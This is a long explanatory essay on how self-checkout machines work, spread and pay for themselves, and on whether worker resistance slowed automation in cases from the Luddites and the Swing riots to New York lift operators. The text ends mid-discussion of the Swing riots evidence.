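# Self-service checkouts and worker resistance to automation: what the historical cases show

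## Self-checkout: how it works, how it spread and what it saves

In self-checkout, customers scan, bag and pay for their own goods at a machine called a self-checkout station. An employee called the attendant watches a group of stations and helps when something goes wrong. In a staffed lane, a cashier scans the goods and takes the money. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, opened the first stations in a store near Atlanta in 1986. Shops on every inhabited continent now have them.

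The stations are a labour-replacing technology. They take over tasks that shops used to pay people to do, so the same sales need fewer paid hours. Shop workers saw this early. In 1990, when only 11 supermarkets had the machines, a spokesman for the United Food and Commercial Workers, the union that represents American grocery staff, told Schoenburg (1990), an Associated Press reporter, that few customers would find it convenient to do the store's work. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-Scan Checkouts Register With Grocers* reported that by 2003 the union was calling the machines a threat to one of the best-paid jobs in the shop. The machines spread anyway, but the objections may still have had an effect, since without them the machines might have come sooner or cut more jobs.

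### How a station works

Shops had customers doing some of the work long before self-checkout machines existed. Until the early twentieth century, grocers' clerks fetched goods from behind a counter. Piggly Wiggly, which Clarence Saunders opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 1916, let shoppers take items off the shelves themselves, and the format became the norm. Staff still ran the checkout because someone had to read the price of each item and key it in. Bar codes made that unnecessary. In June 1974, a cashier in Troy, Ohio, rang up the first sale by scanning a bar code, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Self-Checkout Revolution* (2024). Once a scanner could find the price, customers could ring up their own goods without training or pay.

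Shops still needed some way to make sure that customers had scanned everything. The usual solution is to weigh the shopping. Howard Schneider (1992), in *Automated point-of-sale machine*, a patent for an improved design, laid out a sequence that stations still broadly follow:

1. The customer passes an item over the scanner, and the computer looks it up in a table that holds its price and expected weight.
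2. The customer puts the item in a bag that stands on a scale. If the reading rises by about the expected weight, the customer can go on to the next item. If it does not, the station prompts the customer and alerts the attendant.
3. For loose fruit and other goods without a bar code, the customer picks the product from a menu on the screen, or the attendant identifies it from a camera image.
4. The customer pays, at the station or at the attendant's desk.
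5. Once the payment has gone through, the customer can lift the bags off the scale without setting off a warning.

The earliest lanes, made by the Florida company CheckRobot, were clumsier. The conveyor belt ran backwards if a shopper put an unscanned or switched item on it, and after scanning, shoppers carried a receipt to a central cashier.

The weight check will stop someone who scans an apple and bags a ten-pound turkey, an example from The Christian Science Monitor's *Call it the real express lane*. But a scale cannot distinguish between two products of equal weight or detect an item that never touches it. Cameras and employees help cover these gaps. In Howard Schneider's design, an employee had to approve a picture of the cart and the floor before the customer could take the bags. *Self-checkout technology faces a reckoning* (D'Innocenzio, 2023) reports that at most Kroger stores, image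 software flags a missed scan on the screen, and a light above the station blinks if the customer cannot correct it.

Self-checkout shifts scanning, looking up produce, bagging and working the payment terminal from the cashier to the customer. Santiago Gallino, who teaches operations at the Wharton School, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *is self checkout a failed experiment* that retailers "are basically transferring the labor to the customer". The attendant still does what the shop will not leave to customers, such as checking the age of someone buying alcohol or watching for theft, and also takes on some new work. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024), a survey of American service workers, describes staff clearing constant false alarms about unexpected items in the bagging area and placating the customers who set them off.

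Self-checkout eliminates a few tasks, including counting out change and asking customers whether they found everything. Of the stations shipped in 2024, 71% do not accept cash at all, according to *Retailers Invest in Self-checkout Solutions Despite Shrinkage Concerns*, a release from the market-research firm Datos Insights. Gallino regards no longer asking customers whether they found everything as a real loss, because their answers told managers what the shop was getting wrong.

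Self-checkout doesn't make scanning faster. A Kroger vice-president conceded in 1987 that it took shoppers longer and only felt quicker, according to TechSpot's *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout* (2026). In 2001 a spokesman for the Shaw's chain told The Christian Science Monitor that customers could at best match a cashier's speed. The shop benefits because it doesn't pay customers for their slower work. It can also fit four stations in the space of one staffed lane, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's With Long Lines?* (2001), so several slow customers can check out at once.

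### How the machines spread

David Humble, the president of an electronics firm, built a prototype in the early 1980s after standing in a long grocery queue in Florida. The system reached the Kroger store in 1986 after three years of trials and $5 million in spending, according to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts* (2022). This was adoption (a firm's first use of a technology) but not yet diffusion (its spread across the industry). In May 1990 Schoenburg counted only 11 supermarkets with self-checkout, scattered across four American states and Ontario, and all of them kept their conventional lanes.

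One reason is that the early lanes did not save much labour. CheckRobot advertised one cashier for every three to eight lanes, but a newspaper article from August 1990 described one for every two lanes, with other employees standing by to help confused shoppers and someone in the produce department weighing and labelling fruit. The article is quoted here from a patent by Howard Schneider, who had a competing design and therefore a motive to cite it. Still, its account is consistent with the tiny number of installations.

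Kroger tried again in June 1995, with four stations in Middletown, Kentucky, from a young company called Optimal Robotics. This time one employee could oversee all four. In *KROGER TESTS SELF-SERVICE CHECKSTANDS* (Zimmerman, 1995), a Kroger manager said this was an important advantage in a city where the chain struggled to hire. Progress was still slow. By April 1998, twelve years after the Atlanta trial, Optimal had installed just over 35 groups of four, or about 140 stations, according to Business Solutions' *POS VAR* (1998).

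Three years later Optimal had nearly 4,000 machines in about 1,000 stores. It held roughly 75% of the market, so the American total in the spring of 2001 was probably a little over 5,000. That June about 16% of American grocery stores had at least one self-checkout lane, twice the share of the year before. In October 2002 almost 3,000 supermarkets had the machines, according to Sloane's *Check out future of grocery stores*.

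The big chains adopted self-checkout at very different speeds. In late 2003 Kroger had stations in about 300 of its 2,300 stores and Albertsons had just bought 4,000 more machines, while Safeway was trying them in three of its some 1,700 stores. All three bargained with the same union, so the union's strength alone cannot explain why some chains adopted self-checkout sooner than others.

By 2013 there were about 191,000 self-checkout stations worldwide. Europe had 117,000 at the end of 2019, though fewer than 3,000 of those were in Germany. During the pandemic, shops wanted to keep staff and customers apart and could not fill their vacancies. In a survey by FMI, the American food retailers' association, self-checkout accounted for 30% of transactions in 2021, almost double the share in 2018, and 96% of the retailers surveyed offered it.

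Deliveries have stayed high since. Makers shipped nearly 200,000 stations in 2022, by the count in Retail Optimiser's *NCR expands market share in thriving global self-checkout business*, and more than 217,000 in 2023, according to Datos Insights' *Refreshes and Rollouts Lead to a Record Year for Self-Checkout*. The figure dipped to nearly 205,000 in 2024, when some American chains had second thoughts because of theft. It recovered to nearly 220,000 in 2025, the latest full year, according to Datos Insights' *Global Self-Checkout Shipments Return to Historic Highs*. (The firm ranks 2025 second on record, although it had called the smaller 2023 figure a record at the time. Presumably it has revised an earlier year upwards.)

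Shipments overstate growth because many new stations replace old ones. The number of machines in shops today is harder to determine. Datos Insights forecasts nearly 2.3 million by 2031, and its research arm, RBR, predicted in 2022 that the world total would reach 1.5 million by 2026. Together these forecasts suggest that there are now 1.5 million machines or somewhat more, but this is an inference, not a count. Estimates have also differed widely before. DW's 2022 article also cited another firm's figure of under half a million.

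Matt Hopkins, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, studied 39 retailers and found in 2026 that 54% of transactions went through self-checkout. *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026) specifies that this figure covers only stores that have the machines. The rollout continues in places. *Colruyt Group will soon offer self-checkout in 200 stores* (Neerman, 2026) reports that the Belgian retailer had stations in 150 stores in October 2026 and planned to equip another 51 before the end of the year.

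### What the machines save

A hypothetical example shows why retailers buy self-checkouts. A supermarket that is open 100 hours a week pays $120,000 for six stations. They replace 300 hours of cashier work a week but need an attendant during all 100 opening hours, so the net saving is 200 hours. Labour costs $20 an hour, and maintenance costs $12,000 a year. The stations handle $5 million of sales a year. They also increase shrink, the retail term for stock lost to theft, error or damage, by 1% of those sales.

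- Labour saved: (300 − 100) hours × $20 × 52 weeks = $208,000 a year
- Extra shrink: 1% of $5 million = $50,000 a year
- Yearly gain: $208,000 − $12,000 − $50,000 = $146,000
- Payback: $120,000 ÷ $146,000 = 0.82 years, or about ten months

The best check on whether this is realistic comes from the first wave. In 2003 an executive of NCR, a leading maker, told the Los Angeles Times that four stations and a monitoring desk cost upwards of $80,000 and paid for themselves in 12 to 18 months. Analysts in the same article put the saving at 80 to 120 labour hours a week. At the top cashier wage of the time, about $17 an hour, those hours were worth between $71,000 and $106,000 a year. The $80,000 would therefore come back in 9 to 14 months, before counting maintenance and theft, so NCR's claim was at least consistent with the other figures available.

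The example is somewhat generous compared with those figures. If the analysts had a bank of four stations in mind, they expected 20 to 30 hours saved per station, and the example has 33. Its machines are also cheap by current standards. KORONA POS's *how much do self checkout machines cost*, a vendor's guide, gives $15,000 to $40,000 for a grocery station and about $125,000 for a set of four, before installation. The example's $12,000 a year for maintenance may also be low, since *Whats the Real ROI of Self-Checkout?* (Schuman, 2004) gives a consultancy's estimate of $15,000, but even doubling the $12,000 adds less than a month to the payback. One attendant for six stations is at the lean end of the normal range, which The Wall Street Journal gives as one for every four to six.

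The wage is a round figure meant to include payroll taxes and benefits. Each $1 change in the wage changes the yearly gain by $10,400.

Shrink is the least certain assumption. In a newsletter that discusses the Leicester research, Dremin puts self-checkout losses in 2024 at 0.46% of self-checkout sales. Knowledge at Wharton cites 3.5% to 4%, against less than 1% for cashiers, which would make the extra loss about 3% of sales. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

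| Assumption changed | Yearly gain | Payback |
|---|---|---|
| None (base example) | $146,000 | 10 months |
| Stations cost $31,250 each, not $20,000 | $146,000 | 15 months |
| Labour costs $17 an hour, not $20 | $114,800 | 13 months |
| One attendant for every four stations, not six | $94,000 | 15 months |
| Net saving of 120 hours a week, not 200 | $62,800 | 23 months |
| Extra shrink of 0.46%, not 1% | $173,000 | 8 months |
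| Extra shrink of 3%, not 1% | $46,000 | 31 months |

With both the more expensive stations and the 120-hour saving, payback takes about three years. The investment still pays off under most of these changes, but it is much more sensitive to hours and shrink than to the price of the hardware. An extra loss of 3.9% would eliminate the yearly gain. Staffing at the 1990 article's ratio of one employee for every two lanes would also eliminate it, because the attendants would then work the same 300 hours a week that the stations replaced.

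The 200 hours saved may not all be hours lost to workers. Retailers and vendors have said from the start that they wanted to fill vacancies or move cashiers to the deli counter. A manager at one technology supplier told Schuman that retailers answered union complaints by offering to drop self-service if the union could find them 30 or 40 more cashiers. An analyst in the same article disagreed, saying that stores installed the machines only to employ fewer checkers. Both could be right about different shops, since no one loses a job when the machines cover hours that a shop could not have filled.

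### Three questions and four answers

Resistance here means anything workers do to stop a technology, delay it or set conditions on its use, from sabotage and strikes to contract clauses and campaigns for laws. It can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so asking whether resistance slows automation combines several questions.

In the example, each month's delay costs the shop about $12,000, so employers have a reason to fight over dates. But it is hard to tell whether resistance delayed adoption, because that depends on when shops would have installed the machines without it. In 2003, when a labour dispute had idled 70,000 of California's supermarket workers, the retail analyst Greg Buzek told the Los Angeles Times that the state had fewer self-checkout machines than almost anywhere else in the country, even though its labour was more expensive. Resistance could explain the gap, but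 Buzek guessed that Californians expected more service, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

A shop may install all six stations on schedule but still keep a second attendant or an extra staffed lane because a contract or a law requires it. The shop then cuts fewer of the 200 staff hours.

Employers may eliminate all the hours of a job without laying off the people who worked them, by transferring staff or not replacing those who leave. Workers sometimes get better terms simply because an employer expects trouble. Buzek told Schuman that Kroger expected a backlash from cashiers when it introduced the machines, so it gave the staff who worked at self-checkout the most attractive hours and first choice of holidays.

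There are four competing answers, and more than one can be right because they do not all address the same question. The first, and the bleakest for workers, is that resistance fails, because a machine that saves enough money arrives at about the same time and has about the same effect on jobs whatever workers do. The second is that organised workers can delay a machine for years if the employer cannot easily run the business without them. The third is that workers cannot stop the machine but can influence how fast it comes and who bears the losses. The fourth is that workers have little influence either way, and that theft, faults and customers' patience determine how fast the machines spread.

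## The view that worker resistance fails

The six self-checkout stations in the example above earn their owner $146,000 a year on sales of $5 million, or 2.9% of sales. Many supermarkets have profit margins smaller than that, so a shop with the machines could undercut a shop without them. On this view, if cashiers in one shop kept the machines out, their employer would have to match the lower prices out of its profit or lose customers to competitors, and would eventually need fewer cashiers anyway.

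Economists have argued for two centuries that worker resistance fails. In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* in which he withdrew his earlier opinion that machines benefited everyone and accepted that workers had good reason to fear them. He still advised governments not to discourage machinery. He reasoned that owners who could not use machines at home would take their capital abroad, and workers would lose more employment that way than they would have lost to the machines. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr applied similar reasoning to countries, arguing that a European state that suppressed an invention risked falling behind a neighbour that did not.

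Many historians of British industry came to the same conclusion. J. H. Plumb wrote in 1950 that the machine-breaking of the 1810s was "pointless". Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, summed up the usual opinion as "the triumph of mechanization was inevitable". He set out to challenge that opinion, but he conceded that there was a good deal of truth in it and gave one of the better reasons for believing it. He argued that most owners bought machines because they feared that a competitor with machines would bankrupt them, not because they wanted bigger profits. If so, it made little difference whether an owner liked machines or wanted to keep the peace with the workforce.

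The argument works only where the machine is cheaper after counting breakdowns and other losses, and where customers can shop elsewhere. Hobsbawm points out that new machines were rarely an obvious bargain at first. Shoppers don't drive from California to Nevada for groceries, so a unionised grocer in California has to worry only about nearby rivals, such as Walmart.

Competition is easiest to observe when a factory moves. In July 1954 the American Safety Razor Company, which employed 1,400 people in Brooklyn, announced that it would move to Virginia, where wages were about half as high. The union had struck the company in 1951 and 1952. In October 1954, 600 workers occupied the plant for two weeks, and the company withdrew the severance and pension payments it had offered. It moved anyway and took 18 production workers with it. Six months after the plant closed, 74% of the members the union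 surveyed were still out of work. Joshua Freeman, in *Working-Class New York*, concludes that the fight, if anything, left the workers worse off.

But militancy was only part of the reason firms left. The city planned to put housing on the razor company's site, and when researchers asked manufacturers why they were leaving, they most often said they could not find suitable buildings. Moderation did not save the jobs either. The garment workers' union held wages down to keep employers in New York, and its members' hourly pay went from ten cents above the city's manufacturing average in 1950 to 22 cents below it in 1965. Employment in the industry still fell from 340,700 to 241,300. Freeman thinks the union's restraint probably slowed the loss.

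### The Luddites

The Luddites, who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, are the standard example of failed resistance. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, supposedly a knitter's apprentice. The historian Adrian Randall retells a story in which Ludd, told to "square his needles" (adjust his machine), flattened its workings with a hammer instead. Workers in three trades used the name, and their grievances differed.

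In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, framework knitters made stockings on hand-operated frames, a design more than two centuries old. Most rented their frames from merchants called hosiers. The knitters objected to low pay, to the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship, and to "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut and sewn from fabric knitted on wide frames. In February 1811, after a wage agreement broke down, small groups slipped into workshops and removed the jack wires from the frames. They often hid the wires in churches, according to History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites*. The hosiers conceded nothing. On 11 March a crowd attacked wide frames in the village of Arnold, which Murray State University counts as the first incident of the main Luddite period. By February 1812 the knitters had smashed about 1,000 machines, at a cost that The Victorian Web puts at £6,000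 to £10,000.

Some knitters sought legislation instead. Gravener Henson, a Nottingham leader, persuaded Parliament to consider a bill against the worst manufacturing abuses, according to EBSCO. The Commons passed it in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

The Yorkshire croppers objected more directly to machinery. They finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Gig mills raised the surface with rollers, and shearing frames trimmed it with powered shears. Two unskilled workers with a shearing frame could do in a day what took a cropper a week, according to *Luddites Destroy Woolen Machines*. Assuming a six-day week, two days' labour replaced six, at lower pay per day. The croppers wanted mill owners to stop using the machines. A Tudor law had restricted gig mills, but Parliament suspended it in 1803 and repealed it in 1809. On 11 April 1812 George Mellor,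 a cropper from Huddersfield, led about 100 men against William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Armed guards drove them off and mortally wounded two. Later that month Mellor and others killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

Handloom weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power looms. They had asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 and failed to get it, and in 1812 the price of wheat soared. On 20 March that year they attacked the Stockport warehouse of William Radcliffe, one of the first manufacturers to use power looms, and in April a crowd burned down a weaving mill at Westhoughton.

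The government responded with force. Machine-breaking had been punishable by transportation to a penal colony since 1721, and the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812 made it a hanging offence, according to *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*. Ministers also deployed 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in Portugal in 1808. In Yorkshire the authorities rounded up over 100 suspects and indicted 64. The trials opened at York in January 1813, and 17 men were hanged. Grace's Guide lists three for Horsfall's murder and 14 for the attack on Rawfolds, though some of the 14 had instead committed other crimes, such as stealing arms.

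The last large attack came in June 1816, when Luddites destroyed more than 50 lace machines at John Heathcoat's factory in Loughborough. Heathcoat moved production to Tiverton in Devon, nearly 200 miles away. By some accounts he had already bought the Devon mill, so the attack may have hastened the move rather than caused it.

The croppers fared worst in the years that followed. According to figures E. P. Thompson cites in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), gig mills in Yorkshire increased from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and machine-driven shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers in 1817, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only part-time work. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars explains some of this lack of work, but the trade never recovered, and by 1820 it had almost disappeared.

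The weavers lost more slowly. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833, according to Edward Baines's history of the cotton industry (1835). Even so, there were roughly as many handloom weavers in 1830 as in 1820, because demand for cloth grew and early power looms handled only the coarser kinds well. By then the weavers' pay had collapsed, and in the 1830s and 1840s their numbers did too.

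No new machine replaced the knitters' stocking frames in these two decades. The number of frames rose from about 30,000 in 1812 to more than 48,000 in 1844. Hosiers went on making cut-ups and knitters stayed poor, but steam-powered knitting became common only after the middle of the century.

So the competition argument fits the croppers closely and the weavers fairly well, while the knitters were mostly fighting about something else. It is also hard to separate the effect of competition from that of the troops. Hobsbawm says innovating owners overcame widespread public opposition "by means of the state." When West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, the government urged both sides to settle, and Parliament approved an agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. The Luddites faced a government that had taken the owners' side, and the owners needed its army to defeat them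 because competition alone was not enough.

### "Collective bargaining by riot"

Hobsbawm mainly argued that historians had misread what most machine-breakers were trying to do. He called the practice "collective bargaining by riot". Workers often broke machines they had no objection to because the damage cost the employer money, and they destroyed wool, haystacks and barns for the same reason.

Breaking frames made sense for knitters who could not easily strike. They worked in scattered villages and had no strike fund. Someone was always desperate enough to take a striker's place, but no one could work a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained why the knitters were using an ordinary strike against one firm, J. and George Ray. Most of its knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt the firm by stopping work. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters, which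 gave the firms control over them, and the clerk thought that smashing the frames was probably the most effective way to put pressure on these firms.

There is good evidence that destroying employers' property sometimes worked. Northumberland miners who burned pit machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise. In 1765 miners smashed machines and set coal on fire, and won the right to choose a new employer when their yearly contract ended. The threat alone could be enough to deter wage cuts. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think owners in the North-East could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

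These gains do not show that the Luddites won anything, and Hobsbawm reports no wage rise for them. But Thompson writes that most hosiers had agreed to pay better rates by February 1812. The agreement came after months of frame-breaking, and the attacks in Nottinghamshire then died down, so it is reasonable to think that the frame-breaking led to the agreement. The higher rates did not last. If the knitters were trying to bargain, they got much less than they wanted, though more than "pointless" implies.

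Hobsbawm also thought machine-breaking could delay a machine's adoption locally, though he accepted that it could not stop industrial capitalism. He rated the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 as perhaps the most successful machine-breakers. His best example among cloth workers is Wiltshire, where shearmen, who did the same job as the Yorkshire croppers, burned barns and attacked mills in 1802. According to an 1816 petition, Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but their number was now increasing daily. That suggests a delay of up to 14 years. Hobsbawm admits that many small employers also disliked the machines, and that he could not tell how much of the delay the workers caused. The West Country later lost much of its cloth trade to Yorkshire. This fits the argument that regions that resist machines lose trade to competitors, but Yorkshire also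 had cheaper coal.

### Did a strike bring in the automatic lift?

Some people go further and argue that resistance speeds automation up. They say a strike shows an employer how much damage workers can do, and a pay rise makes replacing them more profitable. Their usual example is the New York lift operators.

On 24 September 1945, 15,000 lift operators, doormen and other building staff went on strike over a new contract. For about a week they kept more than 1.5 million people from their usual work, and Freeman's *Working-Class New York* gives an estimated loss to the economy of $100 million. An arbitrator then awarded terms that favoured the strikers. In the popular version of the story, told by Gizmodo among others, the strike turned owners and the public towards lifts without operators. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports the economist James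 Bessen's finding that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator was the only one that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

But owners had wanted to save these wages long before the strike. Push-button lifts that needed no trained operator appeared between 1886 and 1895, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. In a later part of that history, Lee Gray writes that Otis, the leading American maker, completed a system in 1925 that could collect several passengers going the same way. In 1927 an Otis representative told building owners that replacing the four operators needed to run two lifts around the clock would save about $4,000 a year. Passengers still had to open and close the doors themselves, which was tolerable in a block of flats but too slow for a busy office tower. The Health Care Blog quotes a lift engineer who dates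 automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in Dallas, far from the New York strike. Since Gray describes much earlier operatorless lifts, the engineer presumably meant the first fully automatic one in a large office building.

The census figures do not show an immediate effect either. These are the numbers of lift operators in the United States, in thousands, from the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex*.

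| | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 13 | 25 | 41 | 68 | 87 | 97 | 77 | 37 |

Five years after the strike there were more operators than before the war. The Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936) reports that an earlier New York strike, in March 1936, involved more than 10,000 workers and 2,500 buildings. The national number of operators also kept rising after that strike.

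The savings were large enough to explain the fall when it came. By 1956 automatic equipment was wanted in every major commercial building with Otis lifts, and Otis projected a saving of $7,000 per lift per year, according to *Otis Elevator Company Inc*. The 1963 plan for the Empire State Building was to automate 58 lifts for $2 million, dismiss 65 operators and recover the money within five years. This implies a saving of about $6,900 per lift per year, close to Otis's figure.

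New York offers the best evidence for the popular story. According to *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), the president of the operators' union said that year that the city had gone from 35,000 operators in 1950 to 10,000, a fall of 71% in 13 years. Census figures suggest that the whole country lost about a third of its operators over the same period, and if the two sources are comparable, the loss outside New York was only about a tenth. New York may have automated faster because of the memory of the 1945 strike or the higher wages the union had won, but the cause could equally have been the city's tall, busy office buildings, where automatic lifts were most useful. The record establishes only that a strike came first and automation came later. A real test would compare cities that had strikes with similar cities that did not.

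### Do higher wages hasten automation?

There is stronger evidence that machines spread faster when wages rise. In *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) studied American manufacturing from 1992 to 2021. They linked customs records showing when a firm first imported industrial robots to census data on about 240,000 firms. States with high and low minimum wages differ in many other ways, so the researchers focused on firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which share a local economy but not a minimum wage.

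A 10% higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by 8.4% of the average rate in the border comparison and by about 8% in the other analyses. This effect is modest. If 100 out of 10,000 firms would normally have bought robots, about 108 would have bought them with the higher minimum wage. The sample covers only single-site firms, which leaves out most of the big carmakers, and import records miss robots made in the United States. Still, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs* that studies in Turkey, China and Germany found effects in the same direction.

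*People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) measured what happened to the workers, which the American study did not, using survey data from 1980 to 2015. After a minimum wage rise, low-skilled workers held a smaller share of the jobs that machines could do, and those already in such jobs were more likely to end up out of work or in a worse job. Older workers in manufacturing were among the hardest hit. Lordan and Neumark did not observe the machines, so their result is weaker evidence about automation than about jobs. Higher wages may also affect which machines are invented. According to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, David Hémous and colleagues found that higher wages prompt firms to invent more automation technology but not more of other things, such as improvements in energy efficiency.

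None of this shows that resisting a machine speeds its adoption. A minimum wage raises the price of labour without giving workers any say over technology, and the 1945 strike was about a contract, not automatic lifts. Many unions ask for both higher pay, which gives employers a reason to automate, and limits on machines, which make automating harder.

The effect of higher pay also depends on how close the machines already are to being worth buying. In the supermarket example, a 10% rise in labour costs, from $20 to $22 an hour, shortens the payback from ten months to about nine. A shop that would have bought the machines at $22 would almost certainly have bought them at $20. But if the machines increase shrink by 3% of sales, the same rise shortens the payback from 31 months to 22, which could persuade a cautious owner to buy them.

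## The view that organised workers can delay a machine for years

Those who think organised workers can delay a machine for years accept that competition pushes employers towards cheaper methods. But they argue that it does so only where employers are free to choose, and that for much of history lawmakers and workers could limit that choice. An owner who expects a machine to pay for itself in ten months may still be unable to install it, because Parliament has banned it or because the only people who can run the business refuse to work with it.

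### Who has a say over a machine

Mokyr's 1990 book warned states against suppressing inventions, and his *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) examines when suppression succeeds. Mokyr argues that opponents of a machine almost always work outside the market, through laws, licences, strikes or arson. Their chances depend partly on how much they stand to lose, since someone whose only valuable skill is about to become useless will fight harder than someone with other work to go to. Opponents who live close together, know each other and have fought over wages before also have an advantage over the customers who would gain from the machine, because those customers rarely organise.

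Mokyr considers the attitude of the authorities crucial. In 1561 the city council of Nuremberg made a coppersmith who had improved the lathe promise not to sell it outside his craft. Mokyr's longest example is the gig mill, which the Yorkshire croppers later fought. He believes officials enforced the 1551 law against it until the last decades of the eighteenth century. He argues that Britain industrialised first because its government consistently backed the innovators, not because British workers objected less. French papermakers, by contrast, used sabotage and arson for much of the eighteenth century to obstruct a machine that beat rags into pulp. Mokyr admits that it is hard to test how much more successful French resistance was than British resistance.

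Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, expressed the idea as a formula:

G = αG<sub>M</sub> + βG<sub>D</sub> + (1 − α − β)G<sub>V</sub>

G<sub>M</sub> is the decision firms would reach in a free market, G<sub>D</sub> is the decision of a designated group, such as a parliament, a court, a panel of experts or a mob, and G<sub>V</sub> is the result of a popular vote. Each is 1 if the decision is to adopt the machine and 0 if it is to reject it. The weights α and β can stand for the shares of cases that the market and the designated group decide. Suppose firms decide 60% of cases, Parliament 30% and voters 10%, and a machine is profitable but unpopular with MPs and voters. Its chance of adoption is 0.6. If its opponents get Parliament to take over another 10% of cases from firms, the chance falls to 0.5 without anyone changing their mind about the machine.

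Opponents have a good reason to want the decision taken out of the market. In a market, a shopper who dislikes self-checkout can queue for a cashier but cannot stop other shoppers from using the machine.

In *Monopoly Rights* (1997), the economists Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott describe a different mechanism, in which workers control something the employer cannot do without. A coalition, such as a union whose members alone may run a certain type of loom, is the only seller of its services to every firm that uses a particular production process. It can insist on more people per loom than the work needs. A firm that wants to avoid this has to set up with another process and overcome the coalition's opposition. If that costs more than the firm would gain, the old process stays in use.

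Economists had usually put the damage from monopoly at a few per cent of output. Prescott and Parente calculated that ending this arrangement could raise output roughly threefold with no extra inputs, because the coalition keeps a whole industry on an inferior method and makes it use even that method inefficiently. The threefold figure comes from a model, not from measurements of an actual country, so it shows how large the damage could be if coalitions had this much power.

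In *Barriers to Riches*, Parente and Prescott argue that such protection for insiders explains much of the gap between rich and poor countries. One of their cases is the Indian cotton industry. According to *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are*, strikes stopped mills from giving each worker more looms in the early twentieth century, while steep tariffs kept out foreign cloth. Between 1920 and 1938, productivity in Indian textiles rose only a third as much as in Japan. The tariffs mattered as much as the strikes, because without the tariffs the mills could have lost their customers to Japanese cloth and the weavers could have lost their jobs.

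The comparison with Japan is an imperfect test because Indian workers were in a stronger position to begin with. The economic-history blogger pseudoerasmus (2017) points out in *Labour repression & the Indo-Japanese divergence* that Japanese mills broke unions and suppressed strikes, which they could do because people leaving farms gave them a large supply of replacements. Still, pseudoerasmus considers labour relations the main reason the two industries diverged, and gives technology and education only a minor part.

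Parente and Prescott leave open why a government would protect a coalition that makes the country poorer. Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee (2004), in *For Sale*, suggest that it does so in return for what lobbyists offer. In their model, workers skilled in the existing technology lobby for a ban on better ones, and for plausible parameter values they often get it. The protection is cyclical, so productivity grows in bursts. Such temporary protection fits the idea of a delay better than a permanent barrier would.

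In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey distinguishes machines that replace workers from machines that make them more productive. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, rulers had little to gain from the first kind and much to fear from people who had lost their livelihoods. According to tradition, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his stocking frame in 1589 because it would ruin the hand knitters. British governments became more willing to accept such machines when merchants and manufacturers gained influence in Parliament, and when falling behind foreign rivals seemed more dangerous than riots at home. On this view, the Luddites failed because the government no longer feared unrest enough to give way.

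Frey's mechanism requires rulers who would rather ban a machine than send in troops, but workers do not need a vote, a union or allies in government.

### The Swing riots

The labourers who attacked threshing machines in 1830 lacked most of the advantages that workers need, according to these accounts. They could not vote, farmers could easily replace them, and the government sent the army against them. Yet Mokyr states that they slowed the machines' spread, and Hobsbawm, as noted above, rated them perhaps the most successful machine-breakers.

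Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers threshed in winter by beating the crop with a hinged stick called a flail, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but the machines improved and spread faster after 1810. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

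The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters. More than 3,000 incidents, many of them arson, took place in 45 counties over the next two years. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. A special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. No one had kept a register of the machines, so the two economists searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers published between January 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that either offered a farm with a machine for sale or rent, or came from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then compared the number of machines with the number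 of riots in each of 9,674 parishes.

Parishes with a recorded machine had a 26.1% chance of a riot, compared with 13.6% for parishes without one. After adjusting for population, distance from the first riot and other differences, each recorded machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, while the average was 0.31 riots per parish.

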